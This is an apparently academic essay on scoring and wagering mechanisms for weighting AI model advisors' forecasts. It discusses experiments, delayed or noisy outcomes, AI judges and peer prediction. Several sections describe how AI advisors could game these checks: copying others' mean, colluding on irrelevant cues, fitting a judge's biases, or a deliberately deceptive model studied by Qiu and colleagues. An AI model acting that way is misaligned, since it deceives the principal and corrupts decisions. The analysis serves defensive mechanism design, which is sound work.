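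WALLA I allows arbitrage, a problem that *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, had found in the weighted-score mechanism. WALLA II prevents arbitrage but gives up normality, so an advisor may gain when a rival improves. Suppose an advisor believes that failure is 50% likely. One rival reports 100%, and another reports 0% with twice the stake, so their stake-weighted average is 33%. If the first rival corrects its forecast to 50%, the average falls to 17%. The advisor believes this new baseline is less accurate, so its expected payoff rises.

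### What the principal has to pay

In the weighted-score mechanism, the amounts won and lost balance because each advisor's loss is compared with an average that includes it. WALLA leaves the advisor's own loss out of the baseline, so winners can win more than losers lose, and the principal has to cover the difference. The charge of c × w² acts as a tax on stakes, which reduces the amount the principal has to cover.

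The worst case for the principal is an advisor that stakes 1 and is exactly right while its rivals are exactly wrong and have staked almost nothing. With c at 1/2, that advisor earns 1 × (1 − 0 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the principal has to supply almost all of it because the rivals staked so little. Luo and colleagues proved that the subsidy never exceeds 1/(4c) when losses lie between 0 and 1, no matter how many advisors take part or how much they stake.

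Doubling c halves this bound, but it also halves every best stake and every expected payoff. Each advisor's share of the total stake stays the same, so c mostly sets the scale of the stakes and payoffs. In practice, the principal may make a profit. In the experiments where Luo and colleagues report payouts, the four models together paid in more than they received.

### Expected advantage is a matter of opinion

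The formula gives the best stake given what an advisor expects, but those expectations may be badly wrong. Suppose advisors A, B and C, who report 80%, 60% and 10%, each know the others' forecasts but think they contain no information that they themselves lack. As in the weighted-score mechanism, all three then expect an advantage, so they all place a stake. Each advisor's expected advantage is the average squared distance between its forecast and the others'.

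Under WALLA I with c = 1/2, the stakes settle at about 0.37 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.42 for C. C gets 45% of the influence only because it is an outlier. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes the same fault in Kelly betting, which in effect treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as its true edge and so produces very uneven returns.

To stake sensibly, an advisor has to know how good its rivals are on this kind of question. It has to learn this from past results, because it can't infer it from its own forecast.

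### Learning the stake from payouts

Luo and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and the medical models Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and attached a small network to each one. This network takes the model's hidden state (the numbers the model has computed internally by the end of the question) as input and produces a stake between 0 and 1.

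After each outcome, an advisor can work out from its own payoff what it should have staked. Dividing the payoff by the stake w and adding back c × w gives the margin by which it beat the baseline. When c is 1/2, the best stake in hindsight equals that margin, or zero if the margin is negative. The network is trained to predict this stake. No advisor needs to see another's forecasts, and the principal never sees any advisor's hidden states.

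This target pushes stakes too high. Suppose that on a certain kind of question an advisor beats the baseline by 0.5 half the time and falls short by 0.5 the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But the ideal stake in hindsight is 0.5 when the advisor beats the baseline and 0 when it doesn't, so a network trained on squared error will learn to stake the average, 0.25, which loses 0.031 per question on average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their training method encourages models to keep participating.

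That may be why all four models lost an average of 0.003 to 0.007 per question on MMLU, although the margin of error includes zero for two of them. On MedMCQA, Aloe and Llama 3.1 made money and the other two lost money. A vendor that saw these results would have its model stake less, or withdraw it. Luo and colleagues expect enough advisors to stay, because models and questions keep changing and nobody can learn exactly when an advisor is outclassed.

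### What the experiments found

The experiments used five datasets: PubMedQA (yes-or-no questions about biomedical research), ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions), MedMCQA, MMLU, and BayesX, a synthetic forecasting set that Luo and colleagues built. The comparison methods that needed no training were equal averaging, weighting each model by how confident its output looked, and weighting it by how well it predicted the question's text. The trained methods included several routers, which pick a model for each question, and stacking, in which one central network takes every model's hidden state as input and sets the weights. Rival vendors would be unlikely to share those hidden states, so stacking is more a reference point than a competitor.

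In the first PubMedQA test, all the advisors were copies of Aloe, and on each question one copy chosen at random could read the relevant abstract. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance (in percent) that a question whose answer is yes gets a higher forecast than one whose answer is no. Guessing scores 50. The table also gives the average gap in squared error, times 100, between the combined forecast and the best copy on each question.

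| Copies | AUC, equal averaging | AUC, WALLA I | AUC, WALLA II | Gap, WALLA I | Gap, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 64.9 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 63.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 | 12.1 | 3.7 |

A single copy with the abstract scored 82.4, so WALLA I nearly matched the informed copy. The networks had learned to stake almost nothing when their copy had no abstract. But WALLA I's gap to the best copy more than doubled as the pool grew, while stacking's gap hardly changed.

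BayesX suggests why. One copy of Gemma 2 received evidence that often moved the correct forecast from near certainty towards 50%. This made the informed copy the least confident one, so weighting by confidence did worse than equal averaging. WALLA I gave the informed copy the largest stake every time. Even so, its combined forecast was off by 9 percentage points on average with four copies and by 24 with twelve, compared with 6 and 8 for stacking. An uninformed copy alone was off by 45 points, so the eleven uninformed copies in the largest pool must have held roughly half the weight between them. Each had a small stake, but the network's output can never be exactly zero, so these stakes added up. A principal with many advisors should probably round small stakes down to zero.

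In the second group of tests, the four different models answered the same questions with no private information. The stakes for ARC-Challenge came from networks trained on MMLU. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Equal averaging | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| WALLA I | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| WALLA I, models calibrated first | 82.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
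| Stacking | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |

WALLA I beat equal averaging on all three datasets, but it beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. On the other two, a principal who already knew that Gemma 2 was the strongest model could have done at least as well by using it alone. With WALLA, nobody had to know this, or that Gemma 2 should have much less influence on medical questions.

The probabilities were less good than the answers. WALLA I's calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) was 7.6 percentage points on MedMCQA, 3.3 on MMLU and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge, while stacking's was about 2 on all three. Adjusting each model's confidence before the round improved WALLA's accuracy on MedMCQA and MMLU but raised the combined forecast's calibration error to 10.6, 8.2 and 8.6 points on the three sets. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so an average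 of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too cautious.

The release manager uses the probability to decide how many engineers to keep on call, so a calibration error of 8 points matters a good deal when the usual failure rate is 5%. One remedy is to correct the combined forecast using its own track record. Another is to replace the weighted average with a weighted geometric mean, which cut the error to between 2 and 3 points with little or no loss of accuracy. But the geometric mean is dangerous with untrusted advisors, because any advisor with a positive stake can force the combined forecast to 0% by reporting exactly 0%.

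### Nobody in the experiments lied

Every forecast in these experiments was the model's own output probability, adjusted in some runs to improve calibration. No participant misreported, colluded or tried to cause a bad decision. The closest case was a PubMedQA test with the four different models, in which one model received an abstract about an unrelated study. WALLA I's AUC fell from 79.8 to 78.0 and stacking's from 81.2 to 80.3. This is a fair test of whether a model can recognize when it has no useful information, but it doesn't test deception, so the case for WALLA's resistance to manipulation rests entirely on the theorem.

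The theorem covers only advisors that want payoff, and an advisor that wants influence can get it by accepting losses. On MMLU the four models' average stakes added up to 0.38, so a fifth advisor that staked 1 would hold 73% of the weight. If its forecasts were as good as the baseline, it would lose 0.5 per question by staking this much, and it would lose at most 1.5 by telling a destructive lie. WALLA's payoff rule doesn't take past losses into account, so it wouldn't stop the advisor from doing the same on the next question.

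A principal who cannot trust the advisors therefore still needs the running weight, with each stake drawn from a balance that the advisor has earned. The running weight limits each advisor's influence, and the advisor decides how much of that influence to use on each question. If the limit is too tight, good advisors will constantly reach it, and the stakes will go back to being all or nothing.

### Overconfident advisors stake too much

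An honest advisor can also gain more influence than it deserves if it is overconfident. Suppose an advisor always reports 95% for the answer it favours but is right only 80% of the time. Its expected loss, based on its own reports, is 0.0475, but its actual average loss is 0.1825. If the other advisors' losses average 0.16, its expected advantage is 0.1125, although it is actually behind by 0.0225. It therefore stakes 0.1125 on each question and loses about 0.009 each time on average.

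These losses give its vendor a reason to fix the problem. When Luo and colleagues calibrated only Gemma 2, its average loss on MedMCQA fell from 0.0093 to 0.0045 per question, and its stake shrank. On MMLU, where it was the strongest model, its stake barely changed and any improvement in its payout was well within the margin of error.

Staking against a betting market is harder, because the opponent is better informed. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had frontier models of early 2026 bet through a simulated season of English football. The models had historical data and could build their own prediction models. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses partly to how poorly the models allowed for errors in their own estimates. The models also had to overcome the bookmakers' margin of about 5%, which advisors betting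 against one another would not face.

### Telling a model about payoffs

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, payoffs influenced the stakes because training adjusted a network to earn more. The release manager's advisors are commercial models reached over the internet, so the manager may only be able to describe the payoff rule in a prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) distinguishes text about incentives, which only changes the information a model has, from a real incentive, which makes what the system receives depend on its results.

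*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer more often when the prompt sets a higher penalty for wrong answers. Ten models from 2025 could answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models kept answering nearly every question, even at the highest penalties and even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

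Yet their stated confidence contained useful information. When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the 91% rule (and its equivalents for other penalties) to each model's stated confidence, every model's results on a very hard exam improved. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 points, scaled by the penalty, to almost exactly zero.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave them the option of declining to answer. Low confidence predicted declining far better than the other explanations they tested. Raising one model's internal confidence signal made it decline less often, and lowering the signal made it decline more often. The models also followed instructions to decline below a given level of confidence.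 Wang and colleagues instead left the models to derive that level from the penalty, which may be the step that fails.

Models asked to place bets do vary their stakes, and larger stakes sometimes indicate more accurate predictions. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) gave three models a million units of imaginary currency to bet on whether other models would solve maths problems. The bettors were right on 74% of bets of 1,000 or less and on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more. The bets paid even odds, so a model maximizing its expected balance would have put the maximum on its few surest predictions and little on the rest. The models spread their money much more evenly, so the payoff rule does not explain their stakes, even though the stakes were a useful signal of confidence.

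Models differ in how they bet, which is a serious problem if stakes become weights. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models to forecast all 104 matches and to bet up to $100 on each. Grok's stakes rose closely with its confidence, with a correlation of 0.85. Claude's correlation was −0.20, because it bet more on long shots that it thought the market had underpriced. Gemini staked an average of $84 per bet and accounted for 48% of all the money staked, although its squared error was the worst of the four by a small margin. All four models' favourites won more often than the models had predicted, so overconfident forecasts don't explain Gemini's large stakes. A principal who used these stakes as weights would have given Gemini nearly half the influence simply because it bet large amounts.

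With commercial models, it is safer for the principal to set the stakes by estimating each advisor's advantage on each type of question from past results and applying the formula. A network like Luo and colleagues' needs a lot of data to make these estimates. Their smallest training set had 8,000 questions, which would take 22 years to collect at one change a day, or 80 days at a hundred a day. With a few hundred outcomes, a release manager could perhaps estimate an average advantage for each of three or four types of change.

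An advisor's stake should not depend on today's forecast. If a more confident forecast led to a larger stake, an advisor whose stake was too small for its advantage could gain by exaggerating, because a slight exaggeration barely lowers its expected score.

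## Scoring when the answer is late, noisy or never known

Every guarantee so far needs an outcome that becomes known soon after the forecast and that no advisor can influence. The release manager usually has one by the next day. Many other questions that people put to AI models resolve less neatly:

| How the question resolves | Example | What the manager can score against |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly and objectively | Will tonight's change cause a failure? | The outcome |
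| After years | Will this database still cope with the traffic in five years? | The outcome, once it arrives |
| Only by a fallible judge | Does this change contain a security flaw? | A reviewer's verdict |
| Never | Would the rejected design have failed less often? | What other advisors say |

### Correcting for a record with known errors

Even the release manager's incident log contains mistakes, since engineers sometimes blame a harmless change for an outage or overlook the change that caused one. Suppose the log omits 20% of the changes that cause a failure and wrongly includes 10% of those that don't. If the manager scores forecasts against the log, an advisor does best by forecasting what the log will show. An advisor that thinks a change has probability b of causing a failure expects the log to include it with probability 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b. If b is 5%, the advisor reports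 13.5%.

*Surrogate wagering*, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside their lottery, removes this distortion by correcting the loss. Let L₁ be the advisor's loss if the change failed and L₀ its loss if the change worked. The manager needs two charges, C₁ for days when the log shows a failure and C₀ for days when it doesn't, that average out to the true loss whatever really happened:

0.8 × C₁ + 0.2 × C₀ = L₁

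0.1 × C₁ + 0.9 × C₀ = L₀

Solving the two equations gives

C₁ = (0.9 × L₁ − 0.2 × L₀) / 0.7

C₀ = (0.8 × L₀ − 0.1 × L₁) / 0.7.

The 0.7 is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the rates added up to one, the log would contain no information about the change, so no correction would exist.

An advisor that reports 70% has L₁ = 0.09 and L₀ = 0.49. The manager charges it −0.024 if the log shows a failure and 0.547 if it doesn't. When the change really failed, the average charge is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, and when it worked, the average is 0.49. The weighted-score mechanism and the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) are both linear in the losses, so every expected payment is the same as with a perfect log, and an advisor that trusts the manager's error rates still does best by reporting honestly.

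The correction makes scores noisier. The gap between C₁ and C₀ is the true gap divided by 0.7, and when 5% of changes fail, false alarms make up 70% of logged failures. At that failure rate, if two advisors each repeat their own fixed forecast every day, telling them apart takes about five times as many days as with a perfect log.

Corrected losses can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so an advisor may owe more than it staked. With error rates of 40%, two advisors that stake equal amounts and claim opposite certainties can each lose 2.5 times their stake (the paper gives 5, but its formula gives 2.5). Chen and colleagues fix this by dividing every payment by the worst possible overshoot, which preserves the direction of the incentives but makes the weights change more slowly.

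### Estimating the errors from the reports

If nobody has measured the error rates, the manager may be able to infer them from how often the advisors agree. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) uses another advisor's report in place of the log. Each question goes to three advisors, and each reported probability is converted to a yes or a no by a random draw that gives yes with that probability.

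Suppose 5% of changes fail, and the average advisor says "failure" for 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. One advisor then says "failure" 13.5% of the time. Two advisors both say it on 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.1² = 4.15% of questions, and three all say it on 2.66%. Advisors who said "failure" at random 13.5% of the time would agree on it far less often, with 1.8% for pairs and 0.25% for triples. The manager uses the three observed frequencies to solve for three unknowns, the failure rate and the two error rates.

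There are two solutions, because the same frequencies would arise if 95% of changes failed and the advisors said the reverse of what they saw. Liu and Chen's method therefore needs one extra bit of information, whether failures are more or less common than successes, which the release manager certainly knows.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Each advisor's error rates and reporting strategy must stay the same across questions, and there must be many advisors and many questions. Most importantly, the advisors' mistakes must be independent given the true outcome. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between language models' errors suggests that they badly violate this assumption. In the extreme case where all advisors make the same mistakes, all three frequencies equal 13.5%, and the equations give error rates of zero and a failure rate of 13.5%. A manager would notice the contradiction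 if they already knew that only 5% of changes fail, but not if they knew only that failures are rare.

### When the outcome comes late

A delay of d rounds leaves the manager with d unresolved forecasts at any time. Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed in 2002 to run d + 1 separate copies of the learning algorithm in turn, so that the outcome of each copy's last forecast is known before it forecasts again. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended this to delays that vary. If the original method's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the copies' total regret is at most (d + 1) × f(T/(d + 1)). For WSU, whose bound grows with √T, a delay of 30 daily rounds multiplies the bound by √31, or about 5.6. This bound holds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. If the losses come from a fixed distribution, Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds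 to regret instead of multiplying it.

The copies keep WSU truthful, but they are a poor defence against bad advisors because they split the track record into 31 parts. At η = 0.1, an advisor with a steady relative loss of 0.3 loses 99% of its weight after about 150 outcomes, which takes about 4,650 days with 31 copies. If the manager keeps a single set of weights and updates it whenever an outcome arrives, this takes about 180 days, and the advisor keeps its full weight for the first 30.

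Using a single set of weights does not worsen the rate of regret. According to *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), Quanrud and Khashabi achieved regret of order √((D + T) ln K), where D is the sum of all the delays. For a constant delay d, this bound grows by the same factor of √(d + 1). *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reduces the regret added by delay to the largest number of outstanding outcomes times ln T, but only for losses that curve in every direction as the weights change. The squared error of a combined forecast does not curve in every direction, because many different weightings of ten advisors produce the same forecast.

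However, a single set of weights slightly weakens the incentive to be honest. What an advisor gains or loses on today's forecast depends on its weight when the outcome arrives a month later, and other outcomes will have changed that weight by then. If those outcomes are linked to today's, the advisor has a reason to report something other than what it believes. The manager can prevent this by setting aside each stake on the day of the forecast, as a bookmaker does. But an advisor that stakes 10% of its free weight every day would eventually have about three quarters of its weight tied up in open forecasts, so its record would count for less in each day's forecast.

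Long delays do more harm when many forecasts concern the same event. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, imagine a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times and the third a hundred times, always before seeing how that coin landed. The right forecast is 50% every time. Yet a forecaster that always says heads recovers all its earlier losses whenever the latest coin lands heads, and one that always says tails does the same when it lands tails. No method can keep its average regret near zero against both, and the weights never settle on the forecaster that always says 50%.

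The release manager would have a small version of this problem if they asked every working day for a year whether a supplier will go bankrupt before December, because all 250 forecasts would share one outcome. If WSU at η = 0.1 treated them as 250 rounds, an advisor that gambled and got lucky would end with over 99% of the weight, even if it started with the same weight as an honest 50% forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues score advisors only on a sequence of questions in which each forecast came after the previous question had resolved. This eventually identifies the best forecasters, but the bounds on how long it takes are very weak. A simpler precaution is to average an advisor's losses over all its forecasts of one event and update the weights once.

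A principal can sometimes use an early indicator instead of waiting for the final outcome. If past projects show how often first-year trouble precedes fifth-year trouble, the principal can use the first-year result as a noisy outcome in the surrogate correction.

### AI judges

Someone has to decide whether a change contains a security flaw, or whether a news event met the wording of a question. AI models can do this cheaply, and prediction markets have begun to test them because traders' money depends on the ruling. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, tested three models on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, using Kalshi's official rulings as the right answers. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the text, GPT-4o in the tables). All three saw the same evidence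 for each question, at most ten web sources published no later than a day after the market resolved.

| Method | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| Single models | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's arguments | 76.1% |

Voting helped very little because the models made the same mistakes, with error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. A majority vote among three models of this quality with independent errors would reach about 91% accuracy.

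The thesis's figures don't support Kota's explanation that persuasive but wrong arguments caused the poor result after debate. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The OpenAI model was right about 75% of the time in the debate condition before it had read anyone else's argument, compared with 82% on its own. Something else about that condition must have lowered accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about whether debate harms AI judges.

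Disagreement among the models was a useful warning sign. When they split, the majority was right 58% of the time. When they agreed and their average confidence was high, as happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. Newer models would probably do better, except on questions where the search missed the decisive fact. In one case, none of the ten sources mentioned that an actor had hosted a television show, and all three models ruled that he hadn't.

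Mistakes like that one consistently go in one direction, so advisors can learn to predict them. As with the incident log, an advisor scored against the judge's verdicts does best by forecasting the verdict, so one that learns the judge's habits will outscore one that only tries to answer the question correctly. Suppose the judge passes 90% of tidy-looking code, flawed or not. An honest advisor that thinks a tidy change is 80% likely to contain a flaw will report 80%. The judge will flag such a change only 10% of the time, so the advisor's expected loss is 0.7² + 0.09 = 0.58. An advisor that reports 10% has an expected loss of 0.09. If this happened on every question and the second advisor already held most of the weight, the honest one would lose 99% of its own weight within about 90 rounds at η = 0.1.

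The surrogate correction can't fix this with the judge's average error rates, because the errors depend on something the advisors can see. Separate rates for tidy code wouldn't help either, because the judge misses 90% of the flaws there and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. These two rates add up to one, so the verdict carries no information about the flaw.

### Paying advisors to predict one another

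Where no judge is good enough, the principal can compare the advisors' reports with each other. *Peer prediction* rewards an advisor when its report helps to predict what another advisor says. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a version of this on language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the second advisor's answer, first without seeing the first advisor's answer and then after seeing it. The first advisor's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. It gains ln 2, or about 0.69, if its answer doubles the probability, and loses the same amount if its answer halves it.

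The idea is that two advisors who examine the same code have little in common except the code, so one advisor's true findings are the best guide to the other's. If all advisors share the same prior beliefs and the others report honestly, an advisor does best by reporting honestly too. This guarantee is much weaker than that of the weighted-score mechanism, under which honesty is best whatever the others do.

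Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores as the reward, without using any correct answers. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction improved as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the report it is given, and a misleading report does more damage to its predictions.

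These results have large exceptions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, scores were negatively correlated with correctness. The correlation between average score and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Most of the deceptive models were also following a prompt to deceive, not trying to raise their scores. When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones with one expert, but honest answers still mostly scored higher with a much smaller expert.

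Advisors can also settle into an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone ignores the question. If all the others answer "no flaw" every time, no advisor gains by looking for flaws. Many schemes, including the logarithmic score, deal with this by giving a score of zero to answers that are always the same. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this isn't enough when advisors can all see an irrelevant feature that is easy to check, such as whether a change has an odd or even number of lines. Suppose half of all changes have a flaw and two advisors each detect it independently with 80% accuracy. They agree 68% of the time, and an honest report scores an average of 0.07. If both report "flaw" whenever the number of lines is odd, they always agree and score 0.69. The paper also proved that no scheme based on reports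 alone can guarantee that honesty scores best, unless it is given the expected distribution of honest reports in advance. AI models trained on similar text share many such features, and could come to base their reports on them during training without agreeing to collude.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a better-informed advisor as the reference. Advisors forecast in turn, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and after every forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast stands in for the outcome. Each earlier advisor earns the amount by which its forecast improved on the one before it, measured against the last forecast. The exceptions are the last few advisors, who get a flat fee because they could have influenced the last forecast too easily. Honesty is an equilibrium if the advisors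 share a prior, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the truth.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on markets that pay traders according to the market's own prices, since such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. The good forecasts from one market on scientific replications are not evidence for this method. Its organisers settled it on final prices, but the traders had expected it to settle on real outcomes.

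### Checking a random sample

Many questions in the "never" row of the table could be answered, but only some of the time. A security team, for example, might have the resources to establish whether a change has a flaw for only one change in ten. Gao and colleagues studied students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants who can re-mark a few. They compared schemes that add peer prediction to these checks with a simpler scheme that doesn't. The simpler scheme rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant on checked essays and gives a fixed reward on the rest. It makes honesty the best choice whatever the other students do. It also needs fewer checks if the peer prediction scheme meets a certain condition, as all the applicable ones they knew of do.

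The release manager therefore updates the weights only after a check. If the manager picks 10% of the changes at random to check once the forecasts are in, any report's expected effect on an advisor's weight is a tenth of what it would be with full checking. Honest reports are still best, but the expected loss of weight from lying is also a tenth as large. An advisor that has to pay for a thorough test will skip it if the test costs more than a tenth of what the advisor would gain from it under full checking. The advisor that needed 150 outcomes to lose 99% of its weight now needs about 1,500 changes, and it keeps some influence throughout.

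Advisors have reason to be honest only if they can't predict or influence which questions the manager will check. Suppose the manager investigates only when an advisor reports more than a 50% chance of a flaw. An advisor that expects to do worse than average can then report 49% and keep its weight. The manager can still safely check some reports more often than others if every report has some chance of being checked and the manager divides the relative loss by that chance. Dividing by a 10% chance multiplies the relative loss by ten, so η has to be at most 0.05 to ensure that no advisor loses more than half its weight at once.

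Kota's plan to send only doubtful questions to people has a similar gap. The three models were unanimous, confident and wrong on 12 questions, which nobody would have checked. If people also checked a random sample of the confident rulings, they would catch some of these errors and, more usefully, could estimate how often they occur. The manager could then use a cheap AI judge on every question, estimate its error rates from the checks and apply the surrogate correction. But these estimates are imprecise when flaws are rare. If 5% of changes have a flaw, 500 random checks would find only about 25, and an estimate that the judge misses 20% of flaws would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

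## Copying, collusion and weight gained without knowledge

The Weighted-Score Update (WSU) moves weight toward advisors with below-average losses. An advisor can get a below-average loss every day without knowing anything about software, by reporting the average of the others' forecasts. Several advisors can do something similar by agreeing on one forecast. The proof that advisors do best by reporting honestly doesn't rule out either tactic, because it covers only what a single advisor should report given its own belief.

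### Reporting the average of the others

Let π be the copier's weight, m the weighted mean of the other advisors' forecasts, and V the weighted variance of those forecasts around m. Whatever the outcome r, the others' average loss is (m − r)² + V. The copier reports m and loses (m − r)², which is smaller by exactly V. The average over all advisors includes the copier itself, so its relative loss is −(1 − π) × V, and its new weight is

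π × (1 + η × (1 − π) × V).

The outcome no longer appears in the formula, so the copier gains whether or not the change fails, as long as the others disagree. Advisor B gained this way in the round with three advisors, because its forecast of 60% equaled the weighted mean of A's 80% and C's 10%.

Suppose the copier starts with a weight of 0.1 and two other advisors, with equal weights, report 20% and 80%. Their mean is 50% and their variance is 0.09, so at η = 0.1 the copier's weight grows by 0.81% in the first round. If the disagreement lasts and neither rival pulls ahead, the copier's weight doubles in about 90 rounds, rather than the 86 it would take at a constant 0.81%, because growth slows as the weight rises. After about 245 rounds, the copier holds half the total weight.

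Copying does no immediate harm, because the combined forecast is m with or without the copier. But it lets a vendor that charges by influence earn money for nothing, and it lets a hostile advisor build up weight that it can use later.

The copier gains weight mainly on days when the advisors are split, and much less when they nearly agree. On an ordinary day, the release manager's forecasts might be spread evenly between 2% and 8%, which gives a variance of 0.0003. At that variance, the copier would need about 27,000 rounds to double a weight of 0.1.

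### What the copier has to know

To be certain of a gain, the copier needs to know the others' forecasts and weights, or their weighted mean, but it doesn't need to match the mean exactly. In their 2014 paper on arbitrage, Chen and colleagues worked out the full range of reports that cannot lose. With rivals at 20% and 80%, that range is 41.7% to 58.3%. For B, it was 49.0% to 67.8%.

If every advisor must submit its forecast before seeing anyone else's, a copier has to guess what the others will submit. Chen and colleagues wrote that advisors in a one-shot mechanism cannot know the others' mean forecast. One of their examples is an advertising exchange where companies bet, within milliseconds, on whether a user will respond to an advert.

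Sealed reports protect the release manager less well. Suppose the copier's guess misses the mean by e. If its misses are unrelated to the errors of the mean itself, its expected weight is

π × (1 + η × (1 − π) × (V − e²)).

When reports are sealed, the copier is no longer certain to gain weight, but it still gains on average if its typical miss is smaller than the typical spread among its rivals. In the example, where the spread is 30 percentage points, a copier that misses by 10 points keeps eight ninths of the gain and doubles its weight in about 100 rounds.

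Guessing that well may be easy. The rivals are commercial products, so the copier's vendor can ask them the same question and average their answers. If the manager publishes old forecasts, the copier can learn from those too. Similar models are easier to guess, but they also disagree less, so there is less to win. The manager should still seal the reports and keep the current weights and any private test logs secret, but these steps don't make copying unprofitable.

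### Scoring against the pooled forecast

The copier profits because the mechanism compares it with the others' average loss, and the loss of an average forecast is smaller than the average loss. Chen and colleagues removed the profit by changing the comparison. Their mechanism pools the other advisors' forecasts into one and compares each advisor with that forecast. In WSU this would make the new weight

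π × (1 − η × (1 − π) × (own loss − loss of the others' mean forecast)).

An advisor that reports the mean now gets back exactly what it staked. Honest reporting is still its best strategy, because it can't influence the forecast it is scored against. Chen and colleagues also proved that every smooth mechanism that is truthful, individually rational and free of this arbitrage scores each advisor against a single reference forecast that depends only on the others' reports and the wagers.

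The table shows the holdings of A, B and C when they stake everything:

| | Original, if the change fails | Original, if it works | Pooled baseline, if it fails | Pooled baseline, if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.595 | 0.395 | 0.580 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.0825 | 0.2825 |
| Left over | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

The first drawback of the remedy is the leftover. When people bet money, the organiser keeps it as profit, but the release manager is left with weights that no longer add up to one. Dividing each weight by the total, or sharing the leftover equally, would reward exaggeration, because the leftover grows when the advisors disagree more. The manager could instead put the leftover in a reserve with its own forecast, such as the long-run failure rate of 5%. A reserve that followed the advisors' average would have the same effect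 as dividing by the total.

Chen and colleagues describe a version that suits a principal who needs forecasts of rare events. When all the forecasts are below 50%, it pools them by taking the square root of the mean of their squares, instead of their plain mean. If the change works, no weight is left over, so on most days the release manager's weights would still add up to one.

The second drawback is the loss of normality. As under WALLA II, an advisor can expect to earn more when a rival moves its forecast toward the advisor's, because that change can shift the baseline away from the advisor's own forecast.

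Chen and colleagues proved that arbitrage exists in any mechanism that is normal, varies continuously with the reports and never makes advisors lose when they all agree. If an advisor's rivals disagree with one another and are moved one at a time to its belief, normality means that each move lowers its expected payoff. Once everyone agrees, that payoff is at least zero, so it must have been positive at the start. This holds whatever the advisor believes, so an advisor that reports certain failure gains if the change fails, and one that reports certain success gains if the change works. Because payoffs vary continuously between these extremes, either one of the extreme reports gains under both outcomes, or some report has the same payoff under both. In the second case that payoff is positive, because its expectation is, so the advisor again gains whether or not the change works.

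Even with the pooled baseline, a copier can gain weight relative to its rivals. An ordinary advisor usually does worse than the average of the others, so it slowly loses weight to the reserve while the copier's weight stays the same. In the example with forecasts of 20% and 80%, if half the changes fail, each rival loses about 0.16% of its weight per round. Under plain WSU, the copier's weight grew relative to theirs by about 0.9% per round.

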